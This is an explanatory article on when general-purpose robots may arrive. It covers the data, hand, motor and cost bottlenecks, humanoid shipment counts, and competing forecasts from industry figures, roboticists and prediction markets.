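# When general-purpose robots will arrive: the data, hand, motor and cost bottlenecks, and how far forecasts about them can be trusted

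## What a general-purpose robot is, and what a forecast of its arrival has to specify

A robot is a built machine that senses the world, or its own body, and has physical effects on the world. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines the word roughly this way, which includes drones, self-driving cars, excavators and surgical instruments under remote control. Nearly all of these machines do one kind of thing. An industrial arm welds the same seam thousands of times at a station that engineers laid out around it, and someone has to reprogram it if the car model changes. A robot vacuum can work in homes it has never been in, but it only cleans floors. A general-purpose robot would do many unrelated physical tasks in unfamiliar places without being re-engineered for each one. No robot on sale in December 2026 meets that definition.

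The robots people buy are specialised machines. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots and more than 199,000 professional service robots in 2024. Households buy tens of millions of robot vacuums and lawnmowers a year, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*.

Most attempts at a general-purpose robot are humanoid, usually because people built stairs, door handles, shelves and tools to fit the human body, so a machine of about that shape can use them as they are. That is a reasonable argument, but the Stanford Emerging Technology Review points out that other kinds of robot are better at moving materials and doing repetitive assembly, and that copying the full range of human movement adds cost without guaranteeing better work. Legs are the part that designers most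 often drop. Hindustan Times describes Reflex, a robot from a Brooklyn company of the same name, which is two metres tall and has jointed arms, but has pincers for hands and rolls on a wheeled pedestal. The IFR still counts such machines as humanoids because its criteria are a human-like appearance and autonomous operation in places designed for people.

"Humanoid" therefore refers to a robot's shape and "general-purpose" to what it can do, so a robot can be one without being the other. For example, a humanoid that can only perform one dance routine is no more general-purpose than a welding arm.

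### Opening a jar

Even a small household job, such as taking a jar of jam out of a cupboard and opening it, requires almost every part of a robot to work.

The robot has to use its cameras, usually in the head and often also in the wrists, to locate the cupboard handle and then a jar that may be behind a bag of flour. Its policy, the learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement, has to pick a path for the arm that doesn't knock the flour onto the floor. If the kitchen looks unlike any in the training data, the robot can fail before it touches anything.

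Next the arm reaches out. Each joint has an actuator, usually an electric motor with gears, which must supply enough torque, or turning force, to support the arm and its load. A one-kilogram jar held 60 centimetres from the shoulder needs about 6 newton-metres of torque at that joint (1 kg × 9.8 × 0.6 m). If the arm weighs four kilograms, with its centre of mass halfway along, it adds about another 12 newton-metres. So two thirds of the torque goes into holding up the arm, and the motor has to supply the full 18 newton-metres for as long as the arm stays out, heating up the whole time.

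A gripper, a simple hand with two parallel fingers, can probably take the jar off the shelf. Unscrewing the lid is harder, because one hand has to hold the glass while the other grips and twists. If the seal gives way at 3 newton-metres and the lid has a radius of 3.5 centimetres, friction at the rim has to supply about 86 newtons. With two finger pads and a friction coefficient of 0.5, each pad must press with 86 newtons, about the weight of nine kilograms. Jam on the lid could halve the friction coefficient and so double the force required. A dexterous hand, with several jointed fingers, can spread that force around the rim and shift its hold between twists, but it also has many more small joints to power and protect.

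Throughout, the robot needs to sense forces, because its own fingers hide the contact from the cameras. Force sensors in the wrist measure the overall push and twist. Tactile sensors in the fingertips measure pressure, sideways drag and the faint vibration of a lid starting to slip. When the seal pops, the resistance vanishes and the hand has to ease off at once, which people do without thinking. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, told Hindustan Times that robot hands can be extremely dexterous yet still less sensitive than human hands; a person can easily find a single grain of sand by touch.

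The battery has to power everything, and a larger one makes the robot heavier, which drains the battery faster.

The success rates of these steps multiply. If the job has ten steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the robot opens the jar on about 82% of attempts. If one step works only half the time, the robot opens only half the jars even if the other nine never fail. That step is the bottleneck, the part of the problem that is solved last and so determines when the robot arrives. Much of the disagreement about when general-purpose robots will arrive is about which step is the bottleneck.

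### How a robot learns the job

Engineers used to program robots by hand, and they often still do for welding arms. But nobody can write down the right finger movement for every jar, so developers now train policies on examples.

One way to get examples is teleoperation, in which a person, often wearing a virtual-reality headset, steers the robot's arms through a task while the robot records its camera and sensor data and its joint movements. A complete recording of one attempt is called an episode. AgiBot, a Shanghai manufacturer, runs a "data factory" where people do this all day in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. The robot then learns from demonstration, which means that training adjusts a neural network until it can take what the robot sensed at a given moment and output the movement the person made next. The method is simple and it works, but its errors are known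 to compound. A small error puts the robot's hand somewhere it never went in the demonstrations, so the network has no good example to draw on and makes a larger error next.

Simulation is the other main source of practice. Inside a physics program, a policy can try a movement repeatedly, with a score for each attempt, thousands of times faster than in the real world. This is how robots get so good at somersaults. It also explains a failure that Jim Fan, director of robotics at the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the "blind gymnast" problem, in which the robot performs its routine well until it meets an unexpected kerb or a small child. Developers can scatter random kerbs through the simulation, which helps. But every simulator leaves things out, such as the exact friction of a surface or the give in a soft material, so the policy performs worse on a real machine. This loss is called the sim-to-real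 gap. A foot on a floor is a fairly simple contact to model. Fingers on a sticky lid with a rubber seal are much harder, which is one reason a robot's acrobatics are poor evidence that it can open a jar.

Some companies are replacing hand-built simulators with world models, which are neural networks that generate an interactive video of a scene in which a policy can be trained. World models struggle with situations outside their training data, so people still have to collect recordings of the real world.

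The program that ties all this together is increasingly a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, which has learned to associate the word "jar" with the look of a jar. They then train it further on robot episodes until it outputs a stream of commands to the joints. The advantage is that one network can serve many tasks and even many robot bodies. Robohub's *Global robotics technology roadmap* (2026) summarises a roadmap by Henrik Christensen of the University of California San Diego, who ranks these models as the most consequential algorithmic development of the period. Models built for other purposes can sometimes control robots too. OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for physical work, learned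 on its own to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm, although painting tolerates much more error than turning a jar lid.

### Four meanings of "arrival"

In a sense, a robot has arrived once it opens a jar on film. But that takes only one success, perhaps after fifty failures, and a teleoperator may be controlling the robot off camera.

Repeatable work at one site requires much more. During 2025, a humanoid called Figure 02 worked for ten months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, positioning metal parts for welding. According to BMW, as relayed in Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026), it helped produce more than 30,000 cars. This was real work, but it was one task in one building, so it provides little evidence of how the robot would perform in unfamiliar places.

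Arrival can also mean a product on sale, in which case it matters what the product does. Noetix, a Chinese company, sells a small humanoid named Bumi for less than $1,600, but Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) explains that its makers designed it for conversation and mobility, not for chores. Tau Robotics will clean a San Francisco home with a humanoid for $60 an hour. How much of that cleaning a remote operator does matters a lot to anyone forecasting autonomy, though it may not matter much to a customer who is paying for a clean kitchen.

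The last meaning is millions of robots in everyday use, which is where robot vacuums are now.

Decades can pass between a robot's first demonstration and its use by the public. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has forecast the field for years, makes a similar distinction using four time scales. Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van driving itself along an empty stretch of autobahn by 1987, and Waymo opened a taxi service with no one at the wheel to the general public, in Phoenix, in 2020. The gap is already long for humanoids too. Righetti's lab at New York University displays the skeleton of one from the mid-2000s. Wear accounts for part of the delay. Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, or about 11,000 a day for five years, and a film of a robot can't show whether they will.

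So a usable forecast should specify the tasks, the kind of place, which of the four arrivals it predicts, the success rate, and how often a person may step in. Otherwise, people can end up arguing over predictions about different things.

Two forecasts that seem to conflict can both be right if they predict different things. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, argued in 2026 that AI can already chain simple acts into complex tasks, so the rest will follow quickly once robots perform the separate acts of dexterity reliably. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind. Brooks wrote in September 2025, in a passage that Scientific American quotes, that the first profitable deployment of humanoids "even with minimal dexterity" was more than ten years away, which means after late 2035. Gajewski's forecast is about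 capability, and it would come true if one robot assembled another by 2028, at any cost and whether or not either was humanoid. Brooks's forecast is about when humanoids will be profitable. The two would conflict only if the robots assembling each other were humanoid, and cheap and dependable enough to deploy at a profit.

Brooks's condition about dexterity matters because a forecast that said only "profitable humanoids" would already be in doubt. Unitree, one of the two largest Chinese makers, is profitable, but its main humanoid sells mainly to researchers and educators.

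Market forecasts give specific numbers of robots but leave out what the robots will be able to do. The research firm IDC expects shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids by 2030 (*From Task Execution to Value Creation*, 2026), while Bank of America expects 1.2 million. Shipments could reach either number even if the robots were used mainly for dance performances.

### How many humanoids there are, and what they do

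Even counts of humanoid robots for 2025 vary by source, from about 7,000 to more than 20,000. The IFR counted about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional service use, excluding consumer and military machines (*Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, The Straits Times, 2026). The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped (Fortune, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted about 16,000 installed, over 80% of them in China, and IDC counted more than 18,000 shipped. The firm Interact Analysis gave the highest count, more than 20,000 produced, of which only around 10% went into real-world applications (Wang, 2026, *Humanoid robot production surges*).

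Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Over 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000. Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts first-half shipments from China alone at more than 40,000. Different definitions of a humanoid may explain some of the gap.

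What the robots are used for matters more than how many shipped. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60% of first-half shipments were for entertainment, data collection or research. Xataka gives a finer split: 33.6% for entertainment and performance, 27% for data and research, 19% for service and guide work, 12.8% for manufacturing, and 4.9% for warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses worldwide therefore accounted for roughly 3,900 robots in those six months.

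One firm, Smart Analytics Global, disagrees and puts more than 70% of first-half shipments in "industrial and commercial applications", as TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports. Different labels may partly explain the gap. Entertainment, service, manufacturing and logistics together also make up about 70% of Counterpoint's split, although Smart Analytics Global seems to put performance in a separate group. The other counters' figures for 2025 fit Counterpoint's split better. IDC found more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, and Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, said that carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots per plant.

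Theme parks, shops and reception desks supplied most of the growth in humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter of 2026. In September, AgiBot began deploying more than 300 robots at Chimelong's park in Zhuhai for entertainment, teaching, visitor services and hotel work. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi says in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) that manufacturing and logistics were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and he expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. Counterpoint's own forecast depends heavily on that growth, because in January 2026 it predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of humanoid installations in 2027.

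## Three views of the date: a few years, a decade or more, or by degrees

Most people in the field would accept that humanoids did little paid physical work in 2026. They disagree about how long that will last. Some expect general-purpose robots within a few years, others in a decade or more. Still others think robots will become general one paying job at a time, with no clear year of arrival.

### A few years

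Most of the people who give short dates run companies that build robots or sell parts for them. The best known is Elon Musk, whose carmaker Tesla is developing a humanoid called Optimus. At Davos in January 2026, he said he expected Tesla to start selling it to the public by the end of 2027, provided it was very reliable, very safe and able to do a wide range of things by then. Tesla doesn't commit to that date in its corporate documents, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk pone fecha a Optimus* (2026). On 3 December 2026, Musk told shareholders to expect "a very useful robot", made at scale, in roughly the fourth quarter of 2027, according to KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*.

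Accounts of that meeting differ on who gets the first robots. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports Musk as saying that Optimus could reach homes in about a year. 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026) reports that the first outside customers will be industrial sites with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock work, and that homes will follow as output grows. The industrial forecast would be much easier to meet. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026) reports that Musk expects a price of $20,000 to $30,000 at full commercial scale. He also thinks Optimus could eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue. It brings in none today, so he has a lot at stake in whether investors believe his dates.

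Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, has made a bolder but vaguer forecast. In March 2025, reporters asked him how people would know that AI had become ubiquitous. He said one sign would be humanoid robots wandering around, which he called "a few-years-away problem" and less than five years off, according to the Reuters report in Business Day (2025). He expected factories to adopt them first, because the tasks there are specific and the surroundings controlled. Taken literally, the forecast is that humanoid robots will be wandering around before March 2030, whether or not they are useful.

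In January 2026 Huang went much further. Asked how long humanoids would take to reach human-level ability, he answered "This year", as Jacobs (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang is calling it*. In the same session he said that fine motor skills were extremely hard, because hands are hard to build and robots have no sense of touch. He expected whole-body movement to come first, then grasping, then fine dexterity. It is hard to see how he thought all of that would fit into twelve months, and with less than four weeks of 2026 left it hasn't happened. *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직"* (권, 2026) reports that Deepu Talla, the Nvidia vice-president in charge of robotics, told reporters in Seoul in November that robot brains couldn't yet handle very precise work with five fingers and that this would take considerable further research. Nvidia sells chips and simulation software to nearly everyone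 in the industry. Its business in robots, cars and drones brings in about $10 billion a year, according to the Wall Street Journal, cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

Alex Gajewski expects robots to start assembling other robots in under two years, and he presumably wants his own lab to build the first one that does. His forecast is also narrow, because a robot could assemble another from delivered parts and still be far from self-sufficient. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, describes real self-sufficiency as AI systems having their own factories, mines, chip plants and robots to run them, with no human labour anywhere.

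Figure, whose robot worked at BMW, has a "master plan" for selling humanoids that can take over jobs designed for people. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes the plan's first phase, which is to build a complete humanoid body, get it to manipulate objects as people do, and put it into the workforce. The quoted passage lists these steps in order but gives no dates.

These people don't all say the same thing, but an argument that most of them could sign would go roughly like this:

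1. Neural networks get better at physical tasks as they train on more examples, just as they did with speech, images and text.
2. Robot bodies, including the hands, are already good enough for most work, or soon will be.
3. Language models can already plan, so a robot only has to learn short acts and a language model can chain them together.
4. Robots get cheaper as companies make more of them, and every robot sold records more examples to train on.

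If all four hold, then once robots are useful enough to sell in volume, each sale brings in more data, the data makes the robots more capable, and more capable robots sell better. General-purpose robots then follow within a few years.

Recent progress supports the first premise. Rev Lebaredian, another Nvidia vice-president, thinks that everyone at the research frontier now believes the basic ingredients exist, according to Antena 3's *Roboți cu abilități similare oamenilor vor apărea anul acesta, spune CEO-ul Nvidia*. Not everyone does, as the next group shows, but progress has surprised people who are hard to impress. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published fifteen manipulation tasks that he thought would stretch the state of the art, including peeling an orange and making a peanut butter sandwich. Within three and a half months, the start-up Physical Intelligence had a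 robot do ten of them, which Holson called "wild", according to Understanding AI (2026). The robot succeeded only about half the time and needed separate training for each task.

Optimists expect robots to supply much more training data once they are in use. A Californian robotics boss told Hindustan Times that 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube gathers video. Measured in hours, this looks wrong. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 30,000 hours every hour, while 10,000 robots can record at most 10,000 hours in that time. He may have been counting several cameras and sensors on each robot.

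The optimists themselves have doubts about the second premise. Hindustan Times reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand, and that makers have benefited from improved motors developed for drones and improved batteries developed for electric cars. But Huang thinks hands are one of the hardest parts, and Musk told investors that it's difficult to make a hand that survives heavy wear, stays soft enough for delicate objects and doesn't wreck its sensors through repeated use. The two most famous optimists are therefore counting on someone to solve the problem of the hand soon, which is a weaker claim than saying the body is ready.

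Gajewski relies most on the third premise. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, assumes nearly the same thing. He wants companies like his to concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes and expects the general-purpose AI companies to take care of long-term planning. Understanding AI doubts that short tasks and planning can be separated so cleanly, because people often learn something during a job that changes the plan. A plumber who feels a pipe flex under the wrench will stop and do something else. If one model handles touch and another plans, the first has to pass on the right information at the right moment, and nobody has shown that this works over a job lasting hours. Still, this seems to be the optimists' strongest premise, because planning is the part of the problem that language models have improved at without anyone working on robots.

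The fourth premise is partly true already. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400, or about $23,000. That may overstate how much cheaper any given robot became, because the average also falls when a company starts selling smaller robots. Making robots in large numbers is harder. Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI, point out that even if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, factories would still need time to build them from physical components. Musk seems to agree. He warned in July that Optimus production would be "extremely slow at first". The robot has about 10,000 unique parts and an entirely new production line at Tesla.

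Another problem with relying on sales to produce data is that a robot learns from the work it does, and most humanoids sold so far work as entertainers, guides or research equipment. Ten thousand robots in theme parks would mostly produce data about theme-park work. For the loop between sales and data to start, customers have to buy robots for the work that general-purpose robots are supposed to learn, before the robots are good at it. Remote operation might get around this. If a person can take over whenever the robot gets stuck, the customer gets a finished job and the maker gets a recording of how to do it.

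### A decade or more

Rodney Brooks makes the most detailed case for a long wait. He too has a financial interest, because his company builds wheeled robots for warehouses and would benefit if investors lost their enthusiasm for humanoids. He writes that investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will take most human jobs in two years.

Brooks agrees with the optimists that a humanoid only makes sense if it can use its hands about as well as a person can. He argues that learning from data worked so well for speech, images and language because people had worked out what to record long before anyone trained a network on it. For speech, engineers cut the signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each one into frequency bands before giving it to the network, using techniques from the telephone industry's work on keeping compressed speech intelligible. For images, they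 gave the network a structure inspired by research on the visual cortex, so that it recognises a cat in the same way wherever the cat is in the picture. For language, the text comes as words and pieces of words, and writing had already turned speech into something that people could store and send.

Nobody has done this for touch, which Brooks considers essential to dexterity, and companies such as Figure and Tesla rely heavily on videos of people using their hands. He concludes that they are collecting the wrong data. He also thinks they are teaching robots the wrong thing. Developers train a policy that maps what the robot senses at each moment directly to an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

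His date comes from what he calls his third law of robotics, a rule of thumb that a robot technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after the first laboratory demonstrations before it is cheap and dependable. He thinks laboratories haven't come close to demonstrating real dexterity. By that reasoning the ten years haven't started, so his "more than ten years" is a minimum, and the date gets a year later for each year without such a demonstration.

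Brooks himself points out a weakness in the argument. Researchers used to think that a machine couldn't master language without some experience of the things words refer to, but language models did, which surprised nearly everyone, including Brooks. Something similar could happen with touch. A video of a hand squeezing a sponge shows how far the sponge gives, and a large enough network might learn to infer the force from that. But the enormous quantity of text used to train language models was already on the internet. If robots need a comparable amount of video with hands clearly in view, someone will have to film a lot of it. The network would also have to infer force accurately enough for a robot to handle an egg without breaking it.

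In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, a separate list that runs to 1 January 2036, Brooks writes that deployable dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". This will be hard to score, because a robot hand half as good as a human one might well strike Brooks as pathetic and still be very valuable. His forecast about profit is much easier to score, because one profitable deployment of humanoids with modest dexterity before late 2035 would refute it.

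In the same list, Brooks predicts that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous for people to stand close to without new kinds of mechanical systems. Someone writing on behalf of Agility Robotics, which makes a walking humanoid called Digit, disagreed in the comments under his essay on dexterity, calling 24 months a conservative timeline for a robot safe enough to work among people in industrial settings. Counted from the essay, that comes to about the end of 2027. Brooks replied that he should not expect it that soon.

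Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks the main problem is the method. He says a robot needs an internal model of the world to predict the result of each possible action and choose between them, and that current methods of training on text or demonstrations won't produce one. He has started a company, AMI Labs, to build such models, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

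The date depends a good deal on whether the data or the method is at fault. If it's the data, companies can start collecting the right kind, which might take a few years. Engineers at MIT have already built a glove with a robot hand attached, so that a person can guide its fingers while its touch sensors record, and a company with a billion dollars could presumably make thousands of something like it. If the method is wrong, the gloves won't help much, and the date depends on when someone invents a better method, which nobody can schedule. Brooks believes both are at fault, which partly explains why he expects such a long wait. If he is right about video but wrong about the method, the robots could arrive sooner than he expects.

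Others expect a long wait for different reasons. Nathan Lepora, a roboticist at the University of Bristol who works on touch, expects hands of human quality in about ten years. A general-purpose robot could arrive earlier if most jobs can be done with worse hands. The reporter for Understanding AI, who interviewed many roboticists in 2026, concluded that it would take "many years — maybe even decades" to overcome all the obstacles: manipulation, unfamiliar places, jobs that last for hours, wear, cost and safety. But a robot could be worth buying for many kinds of work before all of these were solved.

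### By degrees

Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots are short of training data by something like 100,000 years' worth, but he draws a different conclusion from Brooks. He thinks robots can do paid work now if engineers use older methods, such as geometric models and hand-written control, for the parts of a job that learning can't yet handle. A robot that does one job well enough to sell also collects data from real work all day, at the customer's expense. Its makers use the data to improve it, then move on to a slightly different job. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, which takes this approach with machines that sort parcels.

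On this view, the robots to watch are the simpler ones. RJ Scaringe, who runs the electric carmaker Rivian and chairs Mind Robotics, a company that builds factory robots, left the legs off his robot because a factory floor doesn't require them. He told CNN, in a report that KSL carried, that each additional degree of freedom requires a motor, an actuator, a gearbox and a motor drive, so he tries to have as few as possible. He also thinks a factory robot can do without a spine. Reflex, whose robot has pincers and a wheeled pedestal, follows much the same reasoning, though both companies have a commercial interest in the designs they recommend.

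Figure's chief executive describes a choice between a single humanoid that can do millions of tasks and millions of different robots that each do one. Judging by Scaringe's robot, this seems to leave out most of the possibilities. A pair of arms on wheels could do fifty factory jobs that don't involve stairs, and its owner might not care whether it counted as general-purpose.

People who hold this view tend to give dates for particular places. In January 2026 Robert Playter, chief executive of Boston Dynamics, expected robots in factories between 2028 and 2030 and thought homes would probably take another five years, according to Antena 3. That would put household robots between 2033 and 2035. Talla ranks the stages in a similar order. He says mobile robots that carry goods around factories and warehouses, and arms that pick up and move objects, are already in early commercial use, with five-fingered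 humanoids well behind them. 권 also lists the problems he thinks must be solved before robots sell in the millions: accuracy across many tasks, reliability when repeating them, safety, cost and people's unease around the machines.

There are two reasonable objections to Goldberg's approach. The first is that factories have used robot arms for narrow jobs for about sixty years without producing a general-purpose robot. Goldberg's supporters can answer that those arms recorded and learned nothing, so their history is weak evidence about robots that do. The second objection is harder to answer. Understanding AI points out that where a single task justified a great deal of engineering, companies have mostly automated it already with conventional machines. If so, many of the narrow jobs that Goldberg wants robots to progress through may already be taken.

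Whether general-purpose robots can arrive by degrees depends on how much work it takes to teach a robot each new job. Physical Intelligence trained its robot to turn a sock inside out on 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data. The robot succeeds only about half the time, which is too unreliable to sell. But if a worker could teach a robot a useful job to a high standard in a day, thousands of jobs too small to justify an engineer's time would become worth automating, and robots could spread gradually from one job to the next. If high reliability takes months of work for each job, robots may stay in the same few warehouses.

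Brooks's view is surprisingly close to this camp's. He expects plenty of robots called humanoids by about 2040, but with wheels for feet, one to three arms, and in many cases simple grippers or suction cups. They will come in many forms, he predicts, for many specialised jobs. He rules out a two-legged machine that can take over any human job, but Goldberg's route doesn't depend on one.

### Forecasters with nothing to sell

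Unlike nearly everyone mentioned so far, most of the volunteer forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines predictions, wouldn't gain or lose money depending on who believes them. In early December 2026, the site's forecasters expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. Only 16 people had contributed to that estimate, so one or two newcomers could move it by years.

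Metaculus (2024) asks when someone will develop "a reliable and general household robot", which is closer to most people's idea of a general-purpose robot. This question has a few more participants, and in October 2025 the median answer from its 53 forecasters was also August 2032. The middle half of the forecast ran from April 2029 to June 2038, a range that includes Playter's date for homes but not Musk's or Brooks's. Metaculus put a robot that can change a nappy in July 2041. Parents will want a great deal of evidence before they let a robot do this, which may explain the late date.

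Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money, were more optimistic about nearly the same thing. In December 2025 the price on *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* implied a 49% chance before 2030. The Metaculus forecast, which gave a 25% chance by April 2029, implied roughly 30%. The two crowds had the same information and no product to sell, but their estimates still differed by a factor of about one and a half.

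The most encouraging number for optimists is Metaculus' estimate of the chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. It rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026, with 112 forecasters. This is a real change of opinion, but it's less impressive than it looks. Several humanoids already cost less than $20,000, and the wording displayed on the site sets no success rate, so a robot that learns from a video to wave and hand over a cup might be enough. The forecasters list uncertainty about the resolution criteria among the reasons for a yes.

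Forecasters have also doubted Musk's production plans. Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* resolves as yes only if Tesla produces 1,000 robots of one model by the end of 2027. Before Tesla started making Optimus on its new production line in Fremont, California, forecasters gave that a 10% chance. That is a small production run for a carmaker, but the robots must also do their tasks without a person directly controlling them, which may explain the low forecast.

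Two more estimates show how much the answer depends on the task and the unit of counting. In June 2026, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* predicted August 2030, two years earlier than the estimate for the house. In October 2025, 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected 3.47 million sales for domestic tasks before 2031. Counterpoint counted about 38,000 humanoids for all purposes in the first nine months of 2026. For millions to be in homes four years later, output would have to multiply several times over and households would have to want them.

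People with no product to sell mostly name dates between about 2030 and 2032 for roughly general-purpose robots, which is later than Musk and Gajewski predict and earlier than Brooks does. These groups are small, though, and many of their members have probably read the same interviews with chief executives.

### What the disagreement comes down to

Huang and Brooks would probably predict much closer dates if they agreed on the answers to seven questions of fact, because very little of the disagreement comes from temperament.

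1. How many hours of the right kind of data exist, and how fast is the supply growing? Tesla plans to start with recordings of people and then have its robots practise in simulation and in the real world. Brooks thinks recordings without touch are the wrong kind, and Goldberg thinks there is far too little of any kind.
2. Can a robot work with objects and in places that were not in its training data? Epoch AI, reviewing what autonomous robots could do in February 2026, called this the main bottleneck, ahead of speed. If every new kitchen needs its own recordings, a few years is far too short.
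3. Does ordinary work require anything like a human sense of touch? A robot that did a wide range of fiddly jobs reliably with cameras and crude force sensors would undo most of Brooks's case.
4. Can anyone make a jointed hand that survives years of hard use? Brooks says that nobody has yet made one strong and durable enough for industry. If pincers can do most of the paying work, this matters much less.
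5. Can motors small enough to fit in a human-sized arm hold a load through a whole shift without overheating? A short film can't answer this, because overheating takes time.
6. What does an hour of finished work cost, once the owner has paid for repairs, electricity and the person who helps when the robot gets stuck? Musk's $20,000 would buy the machine, and a cheap machine that needs constant help can still cost more than a worker.
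7. Will progress in AI speed up the other six? Gajewski's date depends on a yes. Better models can write simulations and plan jobs, and perhaps design better hands, but someone still has to build each hand and run it until it breaks.

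## How much training data robots need, and how fast it is growing

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that robots are short of 100,000 years of training data. A person would take on the order of 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train large vision-language models, a figure he takes from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. Robots instead need video paired with the commands that moved the robot's motors. The largest such dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of recordings, which many robots working at once had collected in under a year. At one year of data per year, a general-purpose robot with a ChatGPT-sized training set would arrive in 100,000 years.

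Goldberg doesn't mean the date literally. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he wants to show that steering robots by hand at the 2025 pace won't. The accuracy of the number still matters because he bases a forecast on the gap. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says that humanoids fit to be surgeons or butlers won't arrive within the next ten years.

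### Rebuilding the number

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take in about 11 trillion words. A person reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 89,000 years to read that much.

The size of the data gap depends heavily on which language model the robot has to match. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) puts GPT-3's training text at about 300 billion tokens, which would take 1,800 years to read. It also cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens for all good, accessible text, which would take 1.8 million years. GPT-3 was good enough for some paid work, such as writing advertisements. A company that would settle for a robot of that standard faces a gap about one-fiftieth the size of Goldberg's.

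It's also unclear why an hour of reading should be worth the same as an hour of robot recordings. Goldberg suspects that robots need more data than language models do. But 100,000 years isn't a minimum for every kind of learner, since a ten-year-old can open most jars after perhaps 50,000 waking hours, or less than six years of continuous time. A robot may well learn more slowly, because children can feel what they touch and evolution gave them a head start.

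A bigger problem with the division is that it assumes data collection won't speed up. Ten thousand robots recording day and night would gather 10,000 robot-years of data a year and reach 100,000 in ten years. If the number of robots doubled at the start of each year, they would have 70,000 robot-years after three years and the other 30,000 about four and a half months later. A fleet of 10,000 isn't absurd at the rate makers now ship humanoids, but staffing it might be. Teleoperating all 10,000 robots around the clock would take about 42,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

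Growing from one year of data to 100,000 years takes 16.6 doublings. If the data doubled once a year from August 2025, it would reach that total in early 2042. Training sets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI figures that Potter cites, and at that pace robot data would reach 100,000 years around the end of 2033. But the text for language models already existed, whereas someone has to make the robot data, and there are four main ways to do it.

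### Where the recordings come from

Teleoperation produces the recordings that fit a robot best, because they come from the robot's own cameras and joints and contain only movements it can make. But it's slow, and Goldberg points out that eight hours of work gives eight hours of data. Potter adds that each recording occupies a robot as well as a person, that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of what they record is useful for training.

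Data factories such as AgiBot's do this on a large scale, but the totals are still small. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a 5,000-hour collection of robot recordings, of which 1,945 hours came from an AgiBot dataset. Nvidia trained its GR00T 2 model partly on 23,500 hours of teleoperation, or about 2.7 robot-years, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). Compared with Goldberg's figure of one year in August 2025, that implies a doubling every ten or eleven months, which would close the gap around 2040. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that teleoperation alone will close the gap soon.

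Simulation could supply any number of hours of training data, but it is much less reliable for manipulation than for acrobatics, because a small error in simulating contact can change the outcome. For example, if two finger pads each squeeze a 900-gram glass of water with 10 newtons and the friction coefficient is 0.5, they can support up to 10 newtons (2 × 0.5 × 10), which is enough to hold the glass's weight of 8.8 newtons. If condensation lowers the coefficient to 0.4, the pads can support only 8 newtons, so a policy that learned this grip in a simulation with a coefficient of 0.5 would drop the glass.

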